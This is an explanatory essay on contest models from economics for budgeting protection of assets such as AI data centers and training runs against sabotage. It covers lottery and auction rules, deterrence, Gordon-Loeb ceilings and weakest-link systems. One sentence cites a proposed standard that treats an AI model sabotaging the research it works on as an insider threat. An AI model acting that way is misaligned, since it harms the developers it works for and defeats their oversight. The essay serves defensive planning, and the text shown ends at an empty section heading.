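# Attack and Defense Contests: How Much to Spend on Protection Against Sabotage

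## The defender's decision and the terms used to describe it

Commercial data centers became military targets in 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Persian Gulf and Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks as a new front in war.

The owner of such a site has to decide how much to spend on protecting it, what to buy, and who should pay. Economists study such decisions with contest models, a branch of game theory in which one side pays to protect something and the other pays to destroy it. The field owes much to the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967, according to the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*, that firms use up most of a monopoly's profit in the struggle to get it. Researchers have since applied similar mathematics to wars,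 lawsuits, patent races, power grids, pipelines and terrorism.

### One owner, one rival, one budget

The owner of a valuable project, such as a company training a large AI model, faces a rival who gains if the project finishes late or never. The owner divides one budget among building, safety and defense. Building covers chips, data halls, power supply and researchers. Safety covers the work that keeps the AI system itself from doing harm. Defense covers whatever makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it does. Unless a government or another outsider pays for defense, each dollar spent on it comes out of building or safety.

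*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state that buries its data centers to shield them from missiles. It estimates that construction would take three to five times as long as normal and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, diverting money from AI chips, and that insiders and hackers could still get at the project. Developers weigh the same trade-off on a smaller scale. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends exceptional security for models that can automate AI research, even at "substantial innovation costs". For models whose main danger is manipulation, the same framework treats those costs as a reason for lighter security. These recommendations mostly address model theft rather than sabotage.

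### Sabotage, theft and the means of attack

A saboteur tries to delay, degrade or destroy a project, while a thief tries to obtain something the owner has, such as a model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training and needs in order to run. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in working order. According to work on securing weights by RAND, the US research institute, the thief gains direct access to the product of the owner's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing, with almost no limit on abusing it. A saboteur gains none of this and benefits instead from the owner's delay.

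Nuclear regulators have long treated sabotage and theft as separate threats. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains one threat statement for sabotage and another for theft of weapons-usable material, according to its *Threat Assessment* page. The attackers in the two statements are almost identical. The *Purpose and scope* section on nuclear security in the Code of Federal Regulations lists the same means for both: a trained and armed group, inside help, vehicle bombs on land or water, and cyberattack. The attackers differ in what they want. This matters to the guards because they can still stop thieves, who have to leave with the material, after the break-in, while saboteurs can finish their work on the spot.

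Everyday security language can easily blur the distinction between theft and sabotage. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series Glossary* (2014), a draft by the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses "attack" for attempts to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset. An estimate of "the risk of attack" in that sense is of little use for a budget, because theft and sabotage require different protections. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI laboratories, sets three objectives that help separate them: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the asset), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it works when the owner needs it). Theft is a failure of confidentiality, while sabotage is a failure of integrity or availability. For example, encrypting a model's weights protects them against theft but does not protect the laboratory's electrical transformer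 against sabotage.

Saboteurs have four broad means:

- Physical attack damages buildings, equipment, or the supply of power and cooling.
- Cyberattack reaches the project through its networks and software.
- Insider action is the misuse of legitimate access, usually by an employee or contractor. The *SL5 Standard* also counts an AI model that sabotages the research it is working on as a kind of insider.
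- Tampering alters data, software, hardware or the model itself, so that work continues but the result is bad.

The categories overlap, since an insider may tamper and a hacker may cause physical damage, but they differ a good deal in how soon the owner notices. The owner will notice an explosion immediately but may mistake tampering for bad luck because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nobody interferes. An owner worried about tampering therefore has to pay for detection as well as barriers.

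### Contests and the rules that decide them

A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning, and none of them gets back what they spent. For example, two firms that hire lawyers to fight over a patent are in a contest.

The contest success function is the rule that turns the two sides' spending into each side's probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare it to a production function, the formula with which economists turn labor and machinery into output. Let *d* be the defender's spending on a target and *a* the attacker's. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, use a common family of such functions, in which the defender holds the target with probability

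*p* = *d*^*r* / (*d*^*r* + *a*^*r*).

The number *r* measures how much spending matters relative to luck. At *r* = 1 the formula becomes the lottery rule, under which a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, just as a raffle player's chance equals their share of the tickets. As *r* grows without limit, the formula approaches the auction rule, under which the side that spends more is certain to win, as in a sealed-bid auction where the losers also pay their bids. If a defender spends $30 million and an attacker spends $10 million, the defender's chance of winning is 75 percent under the lottery rule, 90 percent at *r* = 2, and 100 percent under the auction rule.

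Effective spending, which weights each dollar by how much it accomplishes, is often a better measure than raw dollars. If a dollar of attack does twice as much as a dollar of defense, the analyst counts the attacker's $10 million as $20 million, and the defender's chance of winning under the lottery rule drops to 60 percent. The formula also implies that a defender who spends nothing is certain to lose to an attacker who spends one dollar. That is absurd for a concrete building, so the analyst should count the protection a site has without any spending as part of *d*.

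Let V be the defender's loss from a successful attack and W the attacker's gain from one. The defender tries to minimize expected loss plus spending, (1 − *p*)V + *d*, while the attacker tries to maximize expected gain minus costs, (1 − *p*)W − *a*.

An equilibrium is a pair of spending plans in which neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. John Nash gave the general definition in 1950. For example, suppose V and W are both $100 million under the lottery rule, and each side spends $25 million. The defender's expected loss plus spending is then $75 million. If the defender alone changes its spending, that total rises to about $75.5 million at $30 million of spending and about $75.6 million at $20 million. The attacker can't gain by changing its spending alone either.

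Under the auction rule, with any pair of fixed sums, at least one side will want to change its spending. A side that expects to lose will either bid slightly more than its rival or spend nothing, and if it spends nothing, the winner will want to spend less too. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable and uses a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. For example, a guard who can watch only one of two gates might toss a coin each night to pick one.

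### How an attacker differs from an accident

Unlike accidents, attacks are intentional, and attackers watch the defense and move to what is weak. Protecting one data hall does not make a flood more likely to reach the hall next door, but it may lead an attacker to target that hall instead. According to IAEA guidance on insiders, since replaced by a newer edition, people with access to a nuclear site have more opportunity than outsiders to choose the most vulnerable target and the best time to act.

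A dollar of protection can be worth less against an attacker than against an accident, because an attacker can choose another target. Suppose an owner has two identical halls, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious fire in a year. Sprinklers that halve the risk in one hall reduce the expected number of fires from 0.04 to 0.03 a year, because the risk in the other hall stays the same. Suppose instead that an attacker will make one attempt, with a 40 percent chance of success against either hall. Guards at the first hall cut the chance there to 20 percent. The attacker sees the guards and goes to the second hall, where the chance is still 40 percent, so the owner is no safer. This shift from a protected target to a less protected one is called deflection. It would be weaker if the attacker could not see the guards, or cared much more about the first hall.

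Attackers can also hit several things at once. Two generators that each fail one day in a hundred will rarely fail together by chance, but a saboteur can choose to disable both. The US nuclear rule therefore requires plant owners to prepare for several groups who attack at several entrances, use diversions and know which equipment matters. But an owner can deter an attacker, unlike a storm, by making the attempt too expensive for what it would gain.

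Engineers can often use records of past failures to plan for accidents. A lack of past attacks is a much weaker guide to future ones, since the rival may not have had a reason to attack yet. Nuclear regulators therefore write a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to withstand. This gives the designer a definite threat to build against, but it treats the attacker's strength as fixed. With a contest model, the analyst can work out how much the attacker would spend in response to each level of defense, but must also estimate what the attacker wants.

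### What the analyst has to know

How much the defender should spend on protection depends on six things: the defender's loss V, the attacker's gain W, each side's costs, who moves first, what each side can see, and how the parts of the system depend on each other.

V is the value that the owner loses through disruption. It consists of the work missed from the attack onward, the lost lead over competitors, the customers who leave, and the repair bill. It excludes the construction cost, because that money is already spent. Suppose a site cost $10 billion, does work worth $1 billion a month, and depends on a $50 million substation. If losing the substation stops work for six months, V for that substation is about $6 billion plus repairs, or some 120 times its price. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* describes how damage to power distribution or cooling can shut down a facility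 whose servers are intact.

An expensive building can also have a low V. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico, contrasts the Yandex strikes, which interrupted services for thousands of companies and civilians, with a strike on a site of the Russian bank Sberbank, where an executive said services were unaffected. The executive had reason to reassure customers, but the claim is plausible because the site was still under construction.

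V is harder to estimate for AI developers than for a bank or a cloud provider. According to the *SL5 Standard*, the value of the most advanced models will come increasingly from internal research, more than from serving customers. Sales figures would then leave out most of the loss, and the analyst would have to put a price on months of lost lead. V also grows with recovery time, the time from a successful attack to restored operation, which a rival may partly control. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report's warning that China would probably delay shipments of the parts needed to repair damaged US sites.

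W may be very different from V. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that slowing the adversary is a central goal in a race, so a delay that matters little to customers may be worth a great deal to a competitor. Other gains have nothing to do with the race. A senior official told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game. The analyst should also weigh the expected harm from retaliation against the gain, and researchers disagree about the result. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a state facing a rival's bid for AI dominance would see its survival at stake and would act to disable the project, which implies a very large W. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that leaders would follow through, because destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation and past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. The strikes of 2026 all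 took place within wars already under way, so they show that states will hit data centers but are little evidence of what a state would do in peacetime to stop a training run. W is probably the least certain of the six inputs, so an analyst should try a wide range of values for it.

Costs matter on both sides because the side with lower costs can do more with the same motive. The order of moves matters because an owner who builds a concrete wall has committed for years, and an attacker can study it before choosing a target. Kovenock and colleagues assume that both sides move simultaneously, meaning only that neither knows the other's choice when making its own. This assumption fits guard rotas and network monitoring better than it fits walls.

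A data center's owner and a rival who might sabotage it have different information. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are large and immobile, and that most are above ground and hard to conceal. A rival can therefore find the site, but will know less about its backups, spare parts or monitoring. The owner may not know who the rival is.

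Finally, systems differ in how many of their parts must survive an attack. A weakest-link system fails if any part is lost. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's example, from 1983, was a ring of dikes around an island. A best-shot system survives if any part survives, like a data set with copies in three cities. Most real sites combine the two, and a budget that is ample for one arrangement can be far too small for the other.

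With these inputs, the analyst can first ask how much to spend on protecting a single target, and how that amount changes when one breach is enough for the attacker to succeed or one surviving target is enough for the defender. The next questions are how an owner should divide a budget among sites, what happens when several owners could be the target, when spare capacity and fast repair do more than protection, and whether the attacker can cancel a dollar of defense for less than a dollar. The analyst can then apply the answers to AI data centers and training runs, compare them with what past high-security programs spent, and draw up a budget for one large site. The last questions are what the spending takes from productive and safety work, and how far the evidence supports the models.

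## How much to spend on one target

The simplest case has one target, such as the substation that feeds a data center, and two sides that both know V and W, the defender's loss and the attacker's gain from a successful attack. Under the lottery rule the target survives with probability *d*/(*d* + *a*). The defender chooses *d* to maximize the value it expects to keep, minus what it spends:

V·*d*/(*d* + *a*) − *d*.

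This comes to the same thing as minimizing expected loss plus spending, because the two expressions always add up to V, which the defender cannot change. The attacker chooses *a* to maximize

W·*a*/(*d* + *a*) − *a*.

### Equilibrium under the lottery rule

Each side should keep spending until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected benefit. An extra dollar of defense raises the chance of survival by *a*/(*d* + *a*)², so the defender stops where

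V·*a*/(*d* + *a*)² = 1.

By the same reasoning, the attacker stops where

W·*d*/(*d* + *a*)² = 1.

The two left-hand sides are equal, so V·*a* = W·*d*. Each side therefore spends in proportion to what it has at stake. Putting *a* = *d*·W/V back into the defender's condition gives the equilibrium:

*d* = V²W/(V + W)²

*a* = VW²/(V + W)²

chance of survival = V/(V + W).

These formulas are the one-part case of a result that Clark and Konrad found in 2007 for systems of several parts. Kovenock and colleagues later proved that the equilibrium is unique, so the analyst does not have to work out which of several equilibria the two sides will reach.

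Suppose the target's survival is worth V = $10 million to the defender and its destruction is worth W = $1 million to the attacker. The defender spends about $830,000, the attacker spends about $83,000, and the target survives 91 percent of the time. The defender's total cost, meaning expected loss plus spending, is about $1.7 million. If W rises to $10 million, each side spends $2.5 million, the chance of survival drops to 50 percent, and the defender's total cost is $7.5 million. The right security budget triples because the attacker gains more from destroying the target, even though the target's value to its owner has not changed. An owner who budgets a fixed percentage of an asset's value for security will not adjust for this.

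### When a dollar of defense buys more or less than a dollar of attack

To work with effective spending instead of raw dollars, let θ (theta) be the number of attack dollars that one dollar of defense can match, so that the target survives with probability *p* = θ*d*/(θ*d* + *a*). The same steps as before give

*d* = θV²W/(θV + W)² and *p* = θV/(θV + W).

The first formula is equivalent to *d* = V·*p*(1 − *p*). The product *p*(1 − *p*) has a maximum of one quarter, when *p* is one half. The defender therefore never spends more than a quarter of V, and spends that much only when the contest is even. The attacker's spending is W·*p*(1 − *p*), so for a given W it is also highest when *p* is one half. The table shows the pattern when V and W are both $10 million.

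| θ | Each side spends | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.83 million | 9% |
| 1 | $2.5 million | 50% |
| 10 | $0.83 million | 91% |
| 100 | $0.10 million | 99% |

Both sides spend little when attack is far cheaper or far more expensive than defense, because more spending would barely change the result. In the first case, the attacker can win with little effort, and the owner's extra spending would be mostly wasted. In the second, an attack is unlikely to succeed, so the owner needs little protection. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a security budget of $830,000 alone whether the target is nearly safe or nearly impossible to defend. The peak at 50 percent depends on holding V fixed. If V grows while W and θ stay the same, the defender's spending keeps rising toward W/θ.

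Many ordinary companies may be near the bottom row of the table. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. They suggest that businesses may neglect security partly because they have calculated that an attack is unlikely, since cyberattacks have needed skilled people, who are scarce, and criminals do not launch an attack that costs more than it is likely to return.

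Murphy and Stone expect AI to make each additional attack much cheaper, which would lower θ. If θ fell from 100 to 10 in the example above, the best defensive budget would rise from about $98,000 to $830,000, but the chance of survival would still fall from 99 to 91 percent. They also acknowledge that the neglect may simply be corporate inertia. In that case, companies did not set their old budgets by weighing the threat, and they may be slow to raise them.

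### Moving first, in plain view

So far neither side has known the other's budget when choosing its own. An owner who builds a wall, by contrast, moves first and in plain view. To find the best budget in this case, the analyst works backward from the attacker's reply. Setting θ back to 1, the attacker's condition gives

*a* = √(W*d*) − *d*

as long as *d* is below W. Once *d* reaches W, the attacker's best reply is to spend nothing. With this reply the target survives with probability √(*d*/W), so the defender maximizes V√(*d*/W) − *d*. The last dollar pays for itself when

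*d* = V²/(4W).

This answer holds when V is below 2W. When V is 2W or more, the formula gives W or more, but the attacker gives up once the defender spends W, so the defender spends exactly W and faces no attack. The next table compares the two cases for a target with V of $10 million, with all sums in millions of dollars.

| W | Defender's budget, hidden | Survival | Defender's total cost | Defender's budget, visible | Survival | Defender's total cost |
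|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 91% | 1.74 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 67% | 5.56 | 5.00 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 50% | 7.50 | 2.50 | 50% | 7.50 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 9% | 9.92 | 0.25 | 5% | 9.75 |

Visibility changes the answer because the attacker's spending now depends on the defender's. As *d* rises from zero, the attacker spends more until *d* reaches a quarter of W, then less and less. A defender with more at stake than the attacker would already spend more than a quarter of W in the hidden contest. It should spend even more when its spending is visible, because each extra dollar also reduces the attacker's spending. A defender with less at stake would start below a quarter of W, where a bigger defense draws a bigger attack, so it should spend less. When the stakes are equal, visibility makes no difference.

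The attacker must also believe that the defense will stay in place. Once the attacker has given up, the owner could save money by sending the guards home, and an attacker who expects that will wait. Concrete is much more convincing than a guard contract that the owner can cancel at a month's notice.

Deterrence also depends on a good estimate of W. Suppose the owner of the $10 million target believes W is $1 million and spends $1 million, but W is really $2 million. The attacker spends about $410,000 and succeeds 29 percent of the time, so the owner's expected total cost is about $3.9 million. Spending $2 million would have prevented the attack. The opposite mistake, spending $2 million when $1 million was enough, wastes only $1 million. An owner with far more at stake than the rival should therefore lean toward the higher estimate.

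Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, reach a similar result with a different rule for who wins. They simplified a RAND model of weapons deployment from around 1951. Their attacker pays a fixed price for each attempt, makes as many independent attempts as seem worthwhile, and needs only one to succeed. The defender moves first and spends money to lower the chance that any one attempt works. Once that chance falls below 1 − e^(−*c*/G), where *c* is the price of an attempt and G is the attacker's gain, the attacker makes no attempts. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering the chance to that level the "Price of Deterrence".

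In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and brings the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. To deter the attacker, the defender must cut the success rate of a single attempt to about 9.5 percent. By their formulas, this costs about $24,000 if attempts start with a 50 percent chance of success, and nearly $94,000 if they start just below 80 percent. Above roughly 80 percent, deterrence costs more than the loss it would prevent. The best budget then drops straight to zero, because spending too little to deter the attacker would only encourage more attempts.

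The lottery rule has no such sudden drop to zero, since V²/(4W) and W meet at V = 2W. The drop thus depends on the particular breach function, and an owner should not put much weight on its exact location. But under both rules a strong enough defender can spend enough to deter an attack. This can cost a large part of V, up to half under the lottery rule and more than 90 percent in the example from Ebel and Mitra.

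### The auction rule

Kovenock and colleagues set out the mixed strategies for any number of targets under the auction rule, where the bigger spender always wins. With one target, these strategies are fairly simple.

Suppose V is larger than W. The defender picks a budget at random between zero and W, with every amount equally likely. The attacker spends nothing with probability 1 − W/V, and otherwise picks a budget in the same way as the defender. If W is larger, the roles swap, so the defender spends nothing with probability 1 − V/W, and neither side spends more than V.

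These odds make each side indifferent among its choices, so neither has a reason to change its plan. An attacker who spends *x* beats the defender with probability *x*/W, so its expected gain is W·*x*/W − *x*, which is zero whatever *x* is. The attacker does equally well by spending nothing, and if V is more than twice W, it spends nothing most of the time.

With V at $10 million and W at $1 million, the attacker stays out 90 percent of the time. The defender spends $500,000 on average, compared with $830,000 under the lottery rule, and the target survives 95 percent of the time. With V and W both at $10 million, neither side ever stays out, and each spends an average of $5 million, twice as much as under the lottery rule, because a slight advantage decides the outcome. The defender's expected loss plus spending is then $10 million, the target's entire value.

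The auction rule can be useful even though real contests always include some luck. Kovenock and colleagues cite proofs that a single contest yields the same expected payoffs and average spending as the auction rule whenever *r*, the exponent that measures how much spending matters relative to luck, is above 2. The analyst therefore has to judge only whether spending matters a lot or a little in a given contest, and doesn't need the exact value of *r* if it is above 2.

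An owner can randomize the parts of a defense that can change from week to week, such as patrols, searches and network monitoring, even though no finance department will set its security budget at random. A rival who can predict these parts can beat them by spending slightly more. An owner who can commit openly has a simpler option under the auction rule. If V is larger than W, it can spend W where the attacker can see it, and the attacker then has nothing to gain by outbidding it.

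### A threat that does not respond

The standard model of cybersecurity budgets has no rival in it at all. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company with one set of information to protect. An attack occurs with probability *t* and, unless the company spends more on security, succeeds with probability *v*, which they call the vulnerability. A successful attack costs λ (lambda). Writing L for *t*λ, the company's expected loss is *v*L. Spending *z* on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to S(*z*, *v*), and the company chooses *z* to maximize

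[*v* − S(*z*, *v*)]L − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb make several assumptions:

- Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and no finite sum removes the risk entirely.
- The company already has some security in place, so new spending carries no fixed cost.
- The company cares only about expected values, and the loss is not catastrophic. They say the model is not meant for national or public assets.
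- Security spending affects the vulnerability but leaves *t* unchanged, and nobody moves first.

They then solve the problem for two classes of breach function, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β measure how much security a dollar buys. In both classes the company should never spend more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

The second class shows where this number comes from. It can take the form *v*·e^(−*kz*), so each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The best budget is then ln(*k*·*v*L)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* is *k*·*v*L, which peaks at 1/e when *x* equals e. The share is smaller if security is less productive than this, because buying much of it would be a waste, and also if it is more productive, because a small amount is enough.

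The 37 percent applies to the expected loss, which is usually far smaller than the value of the asset. If a successful attack would cost $100 million, and an attack has a 10 percent chance of occurring and a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the expected loss is $5 million and the ceiling is about $1.8 million. Many budgets should be lower still. Gordon and Loeb put the ceiling at 25 percent for the first class with β equal to 1. They also show that a company may do best not to spend money protecting its most vulnerable information. In one example from the second class, with L at $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability is between roughly 10 and 70 percent.

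Gordon and Loeb's model includes the lottery contest as a special case in which the attacker's budget is fixed. If that budget is *a*, a defender who spends *z* suffers a breach with probability *a*/(*a* + *z*), which belongs to the first class with β equal to 1. The 25 percent ceiling matches the most that the defender spends when both sides move at once, which is also a quarter of V. But a defender cannot deter an attacker whose budget is fixed, so the model leaves out the case where a defender openly spends half of V to prevent any attack. The model can also mislead an owner who has never been attacked, since *t* will look close to zero even if the existing defenses are what kept the rival away.

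Gordon and Loeb's ceiling does not hold for every breach function that meets their assumptions, a question they had left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits the economist Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, but notes that Hausken departed a good deal from the original assumptions. Willemson's own examples stay closer to them. In the first, a company can eliminate a threat completely for a fixed sum *b*, so the chance of a breach is *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* until spending *z* reaches *b* and zero after that. As *k* falls toward 2, the best budget approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. The same limit holds when he adjusts the function so that a tiny risk always remains, as Gordon and Loeb require. If he also drops a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, *k* can fall toward 1 and the best budget approaches 100 percent.

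When *k* is close to 1, every dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left, so a company that finds the first dollar worthwhile should keep spending until the risk is almost gone. Some real protections work like this, such as replacing the last few machines that run on obsolete software.

According to Ebel and Mitra, the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved in 2012 that the 37 percent ceiling holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Lelarge's proof is in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012). Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), accept that the ceiling can fail when this sort of condition is not met. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025)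 extends the model to attacks that come in bursts.

The ceiling is a reasonable check on spending against threats that do not respond to the defender's choices, such as mass-produced malware, but a poor guide to spending against sabotage by a determined rival, even when the breach function is log-convex. Ebel and Mitra use the same two classes of function as Gordon and Loeb and add only an attacker who weighs costs against gains. They find that the best budget is generally well above the one-sided figure and can approach the whole loss.

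### AI defense and the adversarial discount

In all of these models, a given defense keeps its strength whatever the attacker does. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, May 2026), a theoretical paper, drops that assumption for contests in which both sides use AI. If a company deploys AI to detect intrusions, attackers will use their own AI to evade it, making each dollar of the company's defense less effective. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount.

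He writes the chance of a breach as

*q* = *q*₀*h*(*a*) / [*q*₀*h*(*a*) + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ(*a*)·*d*·*s*)].

Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, *d* and *a* measure how intensively the defender and the attacker deploy it, and *s* is the breadth of the signals that the defender can monitor. The function *h* rises with *a*, because AI makes attacks more powerful whatever the defender does. The function δ (delta) falls with *a*, because the attacker's AI makes the defender's AI less effective. This second effect benefits the attacker only if the defender has deployed AI, so a larger AI defense can raise the attacker's return on its own AI.

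For example, suppose *q*₀ is 50 percent, and ignore the effect of *h*. Let D be the strength of the AI defense, δ·*d*·*s*, and suppose the attacker can buy a tool that halves it. When D is 0, the tool has no effect. When D is 1, it raises the chance of a breach from 33 to 40 percent, and when D is 4, from 17 to 25 percent. When D is 19, the chance rises only from 5 to 9 percent, so the tool helps the attacker most against a defense of moderate strength.

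When the discount is moderate, Bono finds the same pattern in the attacker's best reply, which is to invest more as the AI defense grows and then less once the defense is strong enough. If the discount is small, the attacker stops using AI attacks against a capable defender. If it is large, both sides settle into heavy spending that neither can profitably reduce. Bono concludes that the defender's best level of investment is higher against an attacker who responds this way than in Gordon and Loeb's model.

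Part of this is not specific to AI, since under the plain lottery rule a small visible defense also draws a larger attack, up to a quarter of W. Bono gives a reason to expect a stronger effect when attackers can cheaply study and adapt to a deployed system. He offers no data on how quickly they adapt, and his proof of a single equilibrium excludes cases in which defenses wear down very fast. His *d* and *a* are levels of deployment with no fixed dollar price, so the paper can't be used to set a budget. It does give owners a reason to test an AI defense against attackers who have had time to adapt to it, because a test against last year's attacks will overstate how much protection the money buys.

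Bono's main result concerns defenders with many entry points. If the defender's capacity to process signals is fixed, each new entry point leaves less capacity for the others, and protection at each one falls toward zero as their number grows. If a warning at one entry point fully informs detection at all the others, having many entry points no longer puts the defender at a disadvantage in how much an extra unit of AI helps. The total risk still grows with the number of entry points, because the attacker needs only one.

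## When one breach is enough and when one survivor is enough

Most projects rely on several parts, and the right budget for protecting them depends on whether losing one would stop the work or barely slow it. Economists took the terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" from a theory of public goods that did not involve an attacker.

### From public goods to defense

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) studies how much people voluntarily contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone in a community whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members give. Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people pursue one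 prize and a single success is enough for all of them. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the paper also describes intermediate cases, in which every contribution counts but the smallest counts most.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the three rules to computer security and illustrated them with a walled city. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into the wall, the height of the wall's lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, the height of the highest one.

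These rules apply to sabotage if the protection of each part of the system takes the place of each person's contribution. The attacker's problem is always the reverse of the defender's. An attacker needs only one success against a weakest-link system, and so has a best-shot problem. Against a best-shot system, the attacker must destroy every part, so the attack fails if even one part survives.

In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan give the example of a price-fixing cartel with firms in several countries. The cartel has to hide every firm's part, because the antitrust authorities need only one successful investigation to expose them all. Intelligence agencies can be on either side. They need only one breakthrough to expose a terrorist network, but they have to stop every attack the network attempts. The two problems mirror each other, so an analyst who has solved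 one can solve the other by swapping the two sides.

### A defender who must hold every link

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyzed a defender who must hold several fronts against an attacker who needs to win only one. Suppose a system has *n* identical links and the lottery rule decides each one independently. On each link, the defender spends *d* and the attacker spends *a*. If each link holds with probability *p*, the system survives with probability *p*ⁿ.

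An extra dollar on one link raises that link's chance of holding by *a*/(*d* + *a*)², as it did for a single target. But the dollar helps only if the other *n* − 1 links also hold, which happens with probability *p*^(*n*−1). The defender therefore stops spending where

V·*p*^(*n*−1)·*a*/(*d* + *a*)² = 1,

and the attacker stops where

W·*p*^(*n*−1)·*d*/(*d* + *a*)² = 1.

Together these give V·*a* = W·*d*, so each link holds with probability *p* = V/(V + W), exactly as a single target would. Multiplying the first condition by *d* and the second by *a*, and using the fact that *ad*/(*d* + *a*)² equals *p*(1 − *p*), gives the spending on each link:

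*d* = V·*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)

*a* = W·*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*).

After paying for all *n* links, the defender expects to keep

V·*p*ⁿ[1 − *n*(1 − *p*)].

Kovenock and colleagues give the same spending formulas. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the defender has $10 million at stake and the attacker has $1 million. All sums are in millions of dollars.

| Links | Defense per link | Total defense | Survival | Defender keeps |
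|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 91% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 83% | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.82 | 62% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 3.39 | 47% | 1.3 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 3.50 | 35% | 0 |

With five links, the defender spends more than three times as much as it would on a single target, and still loses the system 38 percent of the time. The attacker spends only about $280,000 in total. Each link gets less protection than a single target would, because money spent on one link is wasted if another fails.

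The formulas also show how much a defender should pay to redesign the system with fewer links. With four links instead of five, the defender would keep about $4.3 million instead of $3.4 million. Eliminating one link is therefore worth almost $1 million, more than the $560,000 the defender would spend guarding it.

A defender can also buy protection that covers every link at once. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this an infrastructure investment and give the example of a command center that serves every front. The defender of a weakest-link system wants equal protection everywhere, so it should buy shared protection whenever this costs less than protecting each link separately to the same level. Suppose a monitoring center provides for $3 the protection that would cost $5 if bought separately for the five links. The defender's total spending falls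 to $2.1 million, its chance of survival rises to 75 percent, and it keeps $5.4 million.

### When the defender gives up

The defender's expected gain reaches zero when *n* equals 1 + V/W, which is 11 links in the example. With more links, the formula gives a loss, which the defender could avoid by spending nothing. But always spending nothing cannot be an equilibrium either, because an attacker who knew the defender would do this would spend almost nothing too, and a small defense would then be worth buying.

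The solution is a mixed strategy. With probability V/[(*n* − 1)W], the defender protects every link, and otherwise it spends nothing. With 21 links, it spends nothing half the time. The other half, it spends about $3.6 million and keeps the system 36 percent of the time, so the system survives 18 percent of the time overall. The defender's expected gain is zero.

In an example from Kovenock and colleagues, a system of four targets is worth 200 tokens to the defender. If it is worth 40 tokens to the attacker, the limit is six targets, and the defender spends about 16 tokens on each of the four. If it is worth 80 to the attacker, the limit falls to 3.5, so four targets are too many and the defender surrenders 17 percent of the time.

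A real owner is unlikely to leave this decision to chance. Beyond the limit, no amount of protection spread over the existing links is worth more than it costs, so the owner should look for ways to remove links, make protection cheaper or reduce the attacker's gain.

Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if the defender has an advantage at each one. If one dollar of defense can match θ dollars of attack, the limit on the number of links becomes 1 + θV/W. Doubling θ would raise the limit in the example from 11 links to 21.

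These results depend heavily on the assumption that neither side sees the other's spending. An owner who can visibly commit to a defense can deter the attacker completely by spending W on each link. For five links, this costs $5 million and leaves the owner $5 million, compared with $3.4 million when the defense is hidden. Spending W on each link is the best visible budget as long as V is at least *n* + 1 times W.

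The second assumption is that luck at each link is independent of luck at the others. If the same luck decided all five, the spending in the table would protect the system 91 percent of the time instead of 62 percent. This could happen if every link relied on the same alarm software, so that a flaw in it would open either all of them or none.

### A defender who needs only one survivor

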